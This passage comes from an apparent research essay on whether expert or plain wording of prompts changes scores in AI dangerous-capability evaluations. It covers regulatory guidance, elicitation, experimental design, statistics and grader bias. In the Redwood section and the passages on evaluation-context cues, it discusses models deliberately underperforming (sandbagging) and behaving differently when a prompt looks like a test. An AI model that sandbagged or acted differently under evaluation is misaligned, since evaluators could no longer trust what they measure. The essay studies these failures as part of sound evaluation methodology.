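DualChem, a newer chemistry test, has a similar origin. The company Scale AI developed it with a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts curated its 600 questions, and evaluators with PhD-level training reviewed them. They are realistic questions that somebody might ask for a good or a bad purpose, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests.

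Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. But DualChem scores models' answers to questions that specialists chose, and a novice might not know enough to ask them. A high score is therefore better evidence of the help a model could give a chemist than of the help it could give a novice.

Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. Wording could matter a good deal at these scores, since models seem least sensitive to it on tasks they have mastered. Refusals probably explain only part of the lost marks, because models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use.

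The EU's Code of Practice also calls for specialist testers. AI companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must use evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. People with that background will tend to write in expert register unless they deliberately avoid it.

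In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, distinguishes question sets from several other kinds of test. The table shows who would normally word the prompts in each.

| Kind of test | Who words the prompts | Likely register |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets in biology or chemistry | Specialists | Expert, often in the style of an exam |
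| Expert assessment of a model's professional skill | Specialists in conversation with the model | Expert but less formal |
| Agentic tasks, for instance in cybersecurity | The evaluator writes the task, then the model works from its own notes and its tools' output | Mostly technical |
| Uplift studies | The participants | Whatever the participants would use |

Plain wording is most common in uplift studies with novices. It isn't a flaw there, because these studies are meant to measure what novices get from a model when they write their own prompts.

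Technical question sets can still use the wrong kind of expert wording. A working biologist might type a terse note about a failed experiment rather than a polished exam question with lettered options. The Network also warns that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Exam prose could plausibly be such a cue, and if it made a model more cautious, this kind of expert wording would lower the score.

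In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what any AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. Batalis, a biochemist, gives the example of a model that can find errors added to published laboratory protocols. This ability is not direct evidence that the model can help a person whose experiment has failed, although the two skills may overlap. The same caution applies to DualChem's scores.

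### How little academic studies disclose

Readers of academic research often can't tell how the researchers worded their prompts. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models on applied tasks, mostly in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They had usable full texts for 4,766 of them.

| What the full text discloses, where it applies | Share of papers |
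|---|---|
| The prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| The date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.18% |

The figure for prompting strategy is less reassuring than it looks, because a strategy can be as general as "zero-shot", meaning that the prompt contained no worked examples. That label doesn't show whether the question used "womb" or "uterine". Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Only 49.1% gave the exact prompt, so nobody outside the research teams can check the register used in the rest.

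Disclosure is improving slowly. The share of papers that reported every applicable setting rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026. None of the 705 education papers or 84 law papers in that part of the audit did.

These omissions matter more because authors often generalize beyond the models they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general. Someone who reads that "AI" failed at a task may not learn that an old model failed with one unpublished prompt.

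The models tested were often well behind the best available. On an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, the median paper's best model trailed the leading one by 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That estimate relies mostly on the assumption that researchers ran their tests 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Either way, anyone who suspects that academic studies understate what AI can do should probably check the model and its settings before the vocabulary of the prompts.

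Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such choices can add up on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. They start with a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and apply nine downgrades, such as less reasoning and weaker tools, to reach 9.9%. The example is rough because six of the nine steps are estimates from related tests, and the three measured ones also switch to an older model.

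The audit provides little evidence about dangerous-capability tests, because it covers applied academic studies and not companies' own safety work. A language model extracted the data from the papers, only a quarter of which had machine-readable full text. Researchers can also use good prompts without describing them in the paper. So the audit shows that outsiders often can't judge elicitation from published studies, but it doesn't show that researchers used plain wording or that better wording would have changed their results.

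### Whether plain wording would lower the score

The experiments that came closest to changing only the vocabulary found little effect, but they mostly used medical or textbook questions with short answers. None tested the long, specialised tasks that some dangerous-capability evaluations use, so whether models do worse with plain wording on those tasks is largely untested.

A model may also refuse to answer in these tests, so companies often test a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. The EU Code requires that evaluation teams have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. The teams must also have the resources to find refusals and software faults that could artificially lower a score.

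Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out how a developer could justify relying on a helpful-only model. The developer lists the behaviours that might make a model perform below its ability, argues that helpful-only training removes most of them, and then argues that the rest are unlikely. Redwood, an AI safety research group, names three such behaviours as examples:

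- deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging
- an aversion to harmful tasks
- a habit of imitating what a human would do when a better method exists

An aversion to harm should be fairly easy to train away. If helpful-only training included some dangerous tasks, a model with such an aversion would probably show it during that training as well as in the test.

A model can also perform below its ability by simplifying its answer for someone who sounds like a layperson. Helpful-only training might not remove this behaviour, because training reliably removes only what it penalises, and people who ask plain questions often prefer simple answers. A helpful-only model could therefore answer every question but give apparent novices less detail. Evaluators could probably fix most of this by asking for a full technical answer.

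### Which misusers would write like experts

Besides vocabulary, potential misusers differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation methods and in their access to computing power, as AISI points out. A programmer who knows no biology might run a model hundreds of times from a script, while a biologist might write excellent prompts in an ordinary chat window. An evaluation that combines expert prompts with an elaborate scaffold represents a well-equipped team and would probably overstate what either person could do alone.

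The error that a test's wording causes depends on whom the test is meant to represent. In the notation introduced earlier for scores, it is

error = S(m, t, test prompt, k) − S(m, t, person's prompt, k)

with the same model, task and tools on both sides. A positive error means that the test overstates what the person would get from the model, and a negative one means that it understates it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds 60% of the time with an expert prompt, 50% with a plain prompt containing the same facts, and 35% with a plain prompt that omits some of them.

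| Person | Success with own prompt | Error of an expert-worded test | Error of a plain test with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 60% | None | 10 points too low |
| Novice who gives all the facts | 50% | 10 points too high | None |
| Novice who leaves facts out | 35% | 25 points too high | 15 points too high |

Even a test worded in everyday language overstates the help a novice would get, because the evaluator usually still supplies a complete problem. The total overstatement would be larger, since the novice must also recognise a good answer and act on it, and the user studies found large losses at that stage.

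Whether an overstatement is a problem depends on the evaluation's purpose. One purpose, which Redwood calls human-bounding elicitation, is to find an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model. The developer has a red team play the attacker, and the result is a valid upper limit if the team is at least as capable as the real adversaries. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled.

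By that standard, an expert-worded test can assess the risk from both specialists and novices, though with some false alarms about novices. A plain-worded test can assess the risk from novices but may not set an upper limit on the risk from specialists. An evaluator who must choose one wording for a safety decision should therefore normally choose the expert one, unless it lowers the score.

A plainly worded test can understate how well a model performs for specialists, but they are often the people who need it least. They can do much of the work in their own field without a model, so it may give them little uplift even if they get the best answers from it. There are also far fewer specialists than novices.

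A specialist in a neighbouring field may be a more worrying case. Someone with general laboratory training might know enough vocabulary to write good prompts and enough science to judge the replies, but lack the specific knowledge a harmful project requires. This person could use much of the expert wording and also gain substantial uplift. A threat model that includes only "novices" and "experts" would omit this case.

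Novices can also get expert wording from the model itself by describing a problem in everyday words, asking the model to restate it as a specialist would, and sending the result back. This takes little skill, and if technical terms help by cueing the model's knowledge, it should recover some of the benefit. The restatement can't supply facts that the novice never mentioned, although a good model may ask for them. The novice also can't easily tell when the model has chosen the wrong technical term. Faghih and colleagues' test of models that reworded questions for themselves suggests that the gain would be modest, although they asked for general paraphrases rather than technical restatements.

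Expert wording can also spread, because one person who finds an effective prompt can publish it for others to paste in without understanding it. Redwood notes that a red team can keep up because it has access to the same published methods as other attackers. Redwood suggests repeating evaluations as methods improve, which works only if the developer hasn't published the model's weights.

Redwood distinguishes all of this from generalization-bounding elicitation, which puts an upper bound on how dangerous a model might become if something in its real inputs "unlocks" the behaviour. An agent working in a laboratory or a software company reads research papers, error messages and colleagues' notes, much of it in dense technical language. If such language brought out abilities that the tests had missed, it could do so without anyone intending it. To guard against this, an evaluator needs not only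 a skilled prompt writer but also test inputs as varied as those the model will receive in use.

### Whether other elicitation closes the gap

If a novice can close a register gap by asking the model to restate the question in expert terms, an evaluator can do the same. Anyone who argues that restating makes novices dangerous must therefore accept that evaluators can also get around plain wording. Whether evaluations miss this risk depends on whether evaluators use such methods.

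The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared what eight developers reported about elicitation for 2025 models. Much of this information comes from system cards, the reports that companies publish about a model's abilities and risks.

| Developer and model | Elicitation reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Longer reasoning, repeated attempts, scaffolds, tools, prompts revised after failures, helpful-only versions |
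| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Up to 12 attempts, tools, scaffolds, prompting, custom training such as helpful-only versions |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds, tools, 10 to 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, prompt engineering |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None mentioned |

Anthropic reported revising prompts after failures in its tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which is probably the closest of these to a remedy for a register gap. A specialist who read vague or oversimplified answers would naturally ask again in more exact terms. But revision also adds instructions and facts, so any improvement would not show that the vocabulary had helped.

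OpenAI did not specify which of its evaluations used scaffolds, special prompts or custom training, so readers can't tell from its general statement how thoroughly it elicited a particular ability. The five developers with nothing listed may have done more than they reported, but outsiders have no grounds for assuming that they closed a register gap or any other.

AISI has tried to make its practice more systematic. Its researchers follow a checklist that includes a baseline, a pilot study and a search for prompting techniques that might improve the result. They share failures as well as successes so that colleagues don't repeat mistakes. AISI still describes elicitation as partly a craft and treats its more intuitive parts as evolving norms. Choosing vocabulary is probably one of these intuitive parts. A specialist is likely to get it right by habit, while a generalist might not think about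 it.

Further training is the strongest remedy, since it recovered most hidden abilities in the experiments with password-locked models. Redwood adds that training can remove a form of underperformance only if the model shows it during training as well as in the test. If a company trains a model on demonstrations in which every question is in expert language, a habit of simplifying answers to plain questions would never appear during that training, so it might survive. Including some plain questions with full technical answers would deal with this.

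It is therefore doubtful that other elicitation leaves the gap open for a developer that revises its prompts, tests a helpful-only version and trains the model on the task. The gap quite plausibly remains for an outside researcher with a small budget who sends each question once through a commercial service. It may also remain for the companies that disclosed no elicitation, but nobody can check this from their reports.

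### What official guidance requires

The most direct rule is in Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code, which requires companies to use elicitation that is at least state of the art, to minimise the risk that a test misses an ability or that the model deceives its evaluators. At a minimum, companies must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in each risk scenario. They must also match the context in which they expect people to use the model.

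Appendix 3, which covers model evaluations, lists prompt engineering among the methods but doesn't mention register or vocabulary. Still, the duty to match misusers fairly clearly means that if a company's scenario involves a trained chemist, its evaluators need to write prompts at least as well as the chemist would. Expert prompts would more than satisfy the rule for a scenario involving a novice.

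The duty to match expected use could instead be a reason to test with plain wording. The Code's examples are scaffolds and tools, but the expected use of a public chatbot also includes plain and incomplete questions. To meet both duties, a company would probably need to test in more than one register.

The Code limits this rule's effect by exempting lighter tests from Appendix 3. Companies run these tests throughout a model's development, partly to decide when to examine it more closely. A plainly worded test that missed an ability could therefore delay the fuller evaluation, although companies must still carry one out before they put the model on the EU market.

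A company can also skip independent outside evaluation if its model counts as no riskier than an earlier one it already judged safe. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. Plain wording would not distort that comparison if it lowered both models' scores equally, but if it lowered only the newer model's scores, the two could look more alike than they are.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and that the margin must account for under-elicitation. Any sensible margin would cover a difference of a few points between scores on plain and technical prompts, but it would not cover a case where a model nearly always failed a task described in plain words and nearly always completed it when the wording was technical.

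US guidance is voluntary and more general. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, aimed mainly at technical staff who test AI systems. The draft covers how to set an evaluation's objectives, choose and run benchmarks, and report the results. NIST also invited comments on when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other methods. The choice of method matters for register because an automated benchmark sends every model a fixed set of questions, while a human expert can rephrase a question after a poor answer.

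The Network's guidance builds on AI 800-2 and contains more detail on elicitation. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the first joint guidance of this kind from the Network's members, which include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The Network's advice on elicitation doesn't mention register, but several of its recommendations would help an evaluator who was worried about register.

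The Network says evaluators should always score every model's answers the same way, but can vary the prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. An evaluator could then use technical wording for a model that responds well to it and plainer wording for another. To compare prompts, the evaluator has to keep the other settings fixed.

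Like AISI, the Network wants evaluators to choose prompts using different questions from those that count toward the final score. It suggests exploring with two to five items, then tuning prompts on about 70–80% of the items and keeping 20–30% for the final test. It also wants evaluators to record each prompt change, the reason for it and its effect, which would show whether anybody had tried technical language.

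Two further recommendations apply to benchmarks whose questions all have the same style. The first is to use more varied items, which reduces the risk that a shared quirk affects the result. The second, for risk assessment, is to consider reporting worst-case statistics instead of an average. With several wordings of each dangerous task, the worst-case statistic would be something like Faghih and colleagues' any-correct score.

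The Network's document covers only existing automated evaluations. It excludes guidance on writing new ones, as well as expert assessments, agentic tests, attacks on safeguards and uplift studies. The identity of the person asking matters most in several of these excluded tests. NIST has since started work on uplift studies. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, invites comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about how to measure uplift.

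## How to design an evaluation that measures the effect of register

The official guidance doesn't explain how to measure a register gap, but an evaluator can measure one experimentally with harmless questions. If technical terms cue a model's knowledge of virology, they presumably cue its knowledge of plant science too. The harmless questions should resemble the dangerous ones in difficulty and length, because a gap is most likely on tasks that a model completes only some of the time.

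### Writing and checking the questions

Suppose a plant scientist writes this question: "Tomato plants show interveinal chlorosis, beginning on the basal leaves. Which nutrient deficiency is most likely?" The answer is magnesium. A plant short of magnesium moves it from old leaves to new ones, so the lowest leaves turn yellow first, while a shortage of iron shows in the youngest leaves. The scientist lists the facts a solver needs (tomato plants, yellowing between the veins, lowest leaves first) and writes a plain version with exactly those facts. The question has to be new, since a model may have memorised one from a public exam.

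Other specialists then check the pair. Each sees only one version and lists its facts. If the lists differ, the writers revise or drop the pair. A plain version might say that the veins stay green, which adds nothing for a reader who knows the word "interveinal", but the checkers have to decide whether it gives other readers extra help. A few specialists should also answer the questions. If they do worse on the plain versions, those versions are probably missing a fact.

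Software can help with this checking but can't replace it. Faghih and colleagues discarded a paraphrase if it shared at least 80% of its words with the original, or if a program could not infer each version from the other. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had a model rewrite 504 research papers in four styles. Every style scored at least 0.997 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals, but scores on a separate measure of factual consistency ranged from 0.895 to 0.982. A general similarity score would probably change little if a long question lost its one phrase about the lowest leaves.

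The questions should be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes sorting questions by difficulty in advance, using a reference model's responses to a neutral version. In a register experiment, the evaluator should sort by the average result across both wordings, because sorting by the expert version alone would favour questions that happen to suit expert wording.

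### Separating the words from the facts

The basic design combines two registers with two amounts of information to make four conditions. A fifth condition tests the effect of who seems to be asking. The scores in the table are invented.

| Condition | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert wording, all facts | Tomato plants show interveinal chlorosis, beginning on the basal leaves. Which nutrient deficiency is most likely? | 70% |
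| Plain wording, all facts | Some tomato plants' leaves are turning yellow between the veins, starting with the lowest leaves. Which nutrient are the plants most likely short of? | 67% |
| Expert wording, one fact missing | Tomato plants show interveinal chlorosis. Which nutrient deficiency is most likely? | 55% |
| Plain wording, one fact missing | Some tomato plants' leaves are turning yellow between the veins. Which nutrient are the plants most likely short of? | 48% |
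| Plain wording, all facts, expert asker | "I am a plant scientist," then the plain question with all the facts | 69% |

The register gap G is 3 points here, the difference between the first two rows. Leaving out a fact lowers the score far more, by 15 points in expert wording and 19 in plain wording. Comparing a typical expert's complete question with a typical layperson's incomplete one would give a gap of 22 points, of which only 3 come from the wording.

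Removing the fact should make the question harder but not impossible. Without the mention of the lowest leaves, magnesium is still a sensible guess for tomatoes, but iron becomes a serious possibility. If the shorter question had no best answer, both registers would score close to zero and the comparison would be useless. In the table, expert wording raises the score by 7 points when the fact is missing and by 3 when it is included. Technical terms may matter more when the question gives less information, or the shorter expert version may still hint at the missing fact, so the checkers need to examine those pairs too.

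Telling the model that a plant scientist is asking closes 2 points of the 3-point gap, which suggests that much of the gap comes from who appears to be asking. This isn't proof, because an outright statement may be a stronger or weaker cue than a few technical terms. A useful extra condition is the expert question with a note that the asker copied it and has no training. If the score stays at 70%, the wording itself probably causes the gap.

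Adding any sentence changes the prompt, regardless of what the sentence says. Burnat and Davidson account for this in their study of whether models behave differently when they seem to be under test. They open every prompt with the same text except for one clause, which describes the request as part of a safety evaluation, a live user's message or a standalone request. A register experiment could similarly open the ordinary plain prompt with a sentence that reveals nothing about the asker's training.

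Each condition needs several paraphrases of each question, perhaps four, preferably by different writers. With only one, an odd sentence could decide the result for that question. The evaluator should average the scores across paraphrases, since the best score may be high by chance.

A finding of no difference is more convincing if the experiment could have detected one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues saw almost no preference for native-sounding English when AI models reviewed the rewritten papers. They then told the models to give weight to linguistic style, and GPT-5.5 favoured the native-sounding version 6.8 times as often as the other. An evaluator could similarly tell a model to give vaguer answers to plain questions and check that the evaluation detects a register gap.

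### A statistical model of the results

A mixed-effects logistic model can estimate all these effects together:

log(odds of a right answer) = αₘ − δᵢ + (β + bᵢ)E + γR + λER + κA + pᵥ

E is 1 for expert wording and 0 for plain wording, R is 1 if a fact is missing, and A is 1 if the prompt states that the asker is an expert.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| αₘ | The ability of model m |
| δᵢ | The difficulty of item i |
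| β | The average effect of expert wording when all the facts are present |
| bᵢ | How far the effect of expert wording on item i differs from that average |
| γ | The effect of the missing fact in plain wording |
| λ | The change in the effect of expert wording when the fact is missing |
| κ | The effect of stating that the asker is an expert |
| pᵥ | The effect of paraphrase v |

The model is "mixed" because it estimates some terms directly and treats others (δᵢ, bᵢ and pᵥ) as draws from bell curves whose widths it estimates. Item difficulty belongs in the model because questions differ so much. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of whether AI models give in to user pressure, differences between items accounted for about 45% of the variation that the other factors did not explain.

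If β is 0.2, expert wording multiplies the odds of success by about 1.22. This raises a model's success rate on an item from 50% in plain wording to 55%, but it adds less than one percentage point if the rate in plain wording is already 95%.

The spread of bᵢ may matter more than β for safety. Suppose β is 0.2 and bᵢ has a standard deviation of 1. Expert wording then multiplies the odds of success by at least 8.7 on the 2.5% of items it helps most, enough to raise success from 10% to 49%. The evaluator has to run each prompt several times to estimate this spread, because one success in expert wording and one failure in plain wording could easily be chance. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces the agency's publication AI 800-3, recommends models of this kind partly because they separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question.

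An experiment with several AI models should estimate a separate β for each. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) used a similar two-by-two design to vary the language of a story about a moral dispute and the language in which a model reasoned about it. Chinese stories made some models more lenient and others harsher, so the average effect was close to zero. *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual models, also found opposite effects that cancelled in the average. An average β of zero could therefore hide a large register gap in one model.

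### A worked example with paired results

A simpler analysis is enough if one model answers each question once in expert wording and once in plain wording. Take 500 items with these invented results:

| | Solved in plain wording | Not solved in plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in expert wording | 290 | 40 |
| Not solved in expert wording | 20 | 150 |

The model solves 66% of the items in expert wording and 62% in plain wording, so G is 4 points. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, only the 60 items with different results carry information about the difference. With b = 40 and c = 20, McNemar's test for paired results gives

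χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 400 / 60 = 6.7

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, and this one has a p-value of about 0.01. A common correction for small samples, which that study uses, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and lowers the statistic to 6.0. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) instead treats the 60 items as coin tosses. If wording made no difference, expert wording would do better on 40 or more of them less than 1% of the time.

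The test doesn't show how large the gap is. Its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √59.2 / 500 = 1.5 points

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 7 points. If the evaluator forgot that both scores came from the same questions and treated them as independent samples, the interval would run from about −2 to 10, and a real difference would look like possible chance.

Some of the 60 results would probably have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. Running the plain version twice shows how many. If about 60 results also change between those two runs, split evenly in both directions, most of the individual changes in the main comparison are noise, but chance still doesn't easily explain the imbalance of 40 to 20.

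Equal scores can also hide many changes in which items a model solves. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared public results for language models with results for smaller copies made to be cheaper to run. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two versions solved different items.

### Showing that register does not matter

A claim that register doesn't matter requires an equivalence test like Xia's, with a margin m set in advance, not just a failure to find a significant difference.

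The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests. One must rule out a gap of +m or more, and the other a gap of −m or less. With each test at the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval falls inside the margin. Xia set a slightly stricter standard by using 95% intervals. In the example with 500 items, the 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points, which shows equivalence within 10 points but not within 5, even though the difference is statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, reports both equivalence and a significant difference for four models. McNemar's test detected differences of up to 4.8 points, well inside a margin of 10.

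What an evaluator can claim therefore depends largely on the choice of margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points out of 100 because that was small compared with the spread of scores and the usual disagreement between human raters. This is reasonable for comparing translations, but it is unrelated to risk. A safety evaluator should set the margin by starting from the decision that depends on the score.

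Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model can complete 50% of a set of tasks, and the model scores 42% on a plainly worded test. If the evaluator allows 3 points for sampling error and 3 for other weaknesses in elicitation, the margin for register should be no more than 2 points. If the plain score were 10%, the margin could be 34 points. Some allowance for sampling error is essential because it makes little sense to call a score of 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky, as Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) point out in *HiBayES*.

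A narrow margin needs many items. If the true gap is zero, the number required is about

n = (1.645 + z)² × d / m²

where d is the share of items with different results in the two wordings. For an 80% chance of success, z is 1.28 if the evaluator wants to rule out a gap in either direction. With d at 12%, as in the example, and a margin of 2 points, that takes about 2,570 items. Singh uses 0.84 for z and gets 1,855, but the chance of success is then only about 60%. The smaller number is right for a one-sided test, which is enough if the evaluator only worries that expert wording scores higher. If expert wording really does score 1 point higher, even the one-sided test needs about four times as many items.

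Luettgau and colleagues describe a Bayesian alternative in which two scores count as equivalent if the range of plausible values for one lies entirely within the range for the other. This is risky with little data, because both ranges can be so wide that they overlap almost regardless of the true scores. It is safer to estimate the difference between the scores and check whether its range of plausible values fits inside the margin.

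The average effect of register can be small even when the effect on a few items is large, so the evaluator should also rerun the items where expert wording seemed to help most.

### Graders who favour technical answers

A technical question often gets a technical answer, and people may like that answer because of its jargon. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) describes nine experiments with 6,698 people. One circular explanation for why some sweets spark when crushed was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." Adding jargon about colliding leptons and electromagnetic waves to such explanations raised satisfaction by 0.68 points, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations, without making them easier to understand. Even invented terms such as "dryholysis" had this effect. People apparently assumed that the jargon filled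 the gap in the explanation.

Adding jargon to complete explanations made them harder to understand and no more satisfying. Lay graders are therefore most likely to overrate a technical answer when it explains nothing. If expert wording in the prompt led a model to give more such answers, these graders could rate the model as more capable with expert prompts even if its ability were the same.

AI graders also respond to style. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, rewrote good answers to 60 school-style tasks in informal English, among other changes. Although told to ignore style, Llama 3.3 70B took 1.90 points out of 10 off informal essays and Qwen 2.5 72B took off 1.20, while both took little or nothing off mathematics and programming answers. People had not scored each rewritten essay separately, so some may have been argued less well than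 the originals.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) found a similar bias towards answers with headings, bullet points and other formatting. People preferred the formatted version of an answer 57% of the time, and four of five AI judges preferred it 73–97% of the time.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues come closest to testing vocabulary. Six AI reviewers gave papers almost the same scores whether the general vocabulary was richer or plainer, but they preferred confident wording to cautious wording. For 21.0% of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but not the cautious one, while the reverse was true for 2.8%. Cautious wording can suggest weaker evidence, so part of that preference may be sensible. The rewriting kept the papers' technical terms, so this experiment doesn't show that AI graders favour jargon, and neither do the other two. But technical answers often sound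 formal and confident, which can raise an AI grade.

The best remedy is a task whose answer can be graded without judging style, such as a question answered by "magnesium" or a program that either runs correctly or doesn't. The answer key should accept everyday names as well as technical ones, and the evaluator should read a sample of the answers that the software marks wrong. In one of Singh's tests, applying a different rule for extracting the final answer to the same responses raised a model's score in school arithmetic from 23.2% to 56.6%.

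If the task needs a longer answer, the grader should see the same version of the question every time, so that the prompt's register can't influence the grade. Burnat and Davidson similarly removed the clause about testing from each prompt before their grader saw it. A checklist of specific points also helps. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon inflated people's ratings of an explanation less after they tried to answer a follow-up question about it, and a checklist likewise makes a grader look for gaps in the answer.

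Another remedy is to have a model rewrite all the answers in one register before grading. The rewriting model could correct a mistake or lose a detail, so this needs a check of its own. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* has a suitable one, which it designed for rewritten consumer complaints. Applied to answers, it would compare versions with stronger and weaker content:

retention = (strong score − weak score, after rewriting) / (strong score − weak score, before rewriting)

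If good and bad answers score 6 points apart before rewriting and 3 points apart afterwards, retention is 50%, and the rewriting has halved the difference the grader can detect between them.

Rewriting also won't help if the grader can't follow the content. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 student solutions that an AI grader had badly misjudged, putting them in a standard format. The grader still badly misjudged 88.9% of them.

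If an AI grades the answers, people should also grade a random sample from each condition. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistical tests directly on raw AI grades. A grading error of the same size in both registers cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, but an error that is larger in one register will look like an effect of register. A second AI grader is also a useful check. When Burnat and Davidson regraded their results with a different model, most of the differences they had found between model families disappeared.

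### What to disclose and what it costs

Singh proposes a five-line standard for claims that two models are equivalent, which also suits claims about register. The evaluator declares a margin, runs the paired test at that margin, reports how many individual items changed along with the difference in scores, compares the number of items with the number required, and releases the result for each item. Singh checked 16 published claims about compressed models, and none declared a margin in advance.

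A report on the effect of register should include the exact prompts, who wrote and checked them, how many prompt pairs the checkers rejected, and the number of paraphrases and runs. It should count refusals separately from wrong answers and describe the grader's instructions. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can still describe their register and publish a few harmless prompts by the same writers.

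The extra runs are cheap for short questions. With 500 items, five conditions, four paraphrases and three runs of each, a model gives 30,000 answers, which cost $300 at one cent each. Burnat and Davidson estimate that running their full design on all their models, with about 20,200 answers per model, would take a total of around 150 hours on a high-end AI chip. The specialists' time would cost much more, since writing and checking 500 sets of prompts would take 1,000 hours if each set takes two hours.

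Long tasks can cost far more to run. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At $200 each, 30,000 runs would cost $6 million. An evaluator could instead take 30 long tasks and run only the expert and plain versions that include all the facts, five times each, for $60,000. That is too few tasks to detect a gap of a few points, but it could reveal a large one. If a model completed eight of the tasks at least once in expert wording but never in plain wording, and no task showed the opposite pattern, the p-value would be about 0.008.
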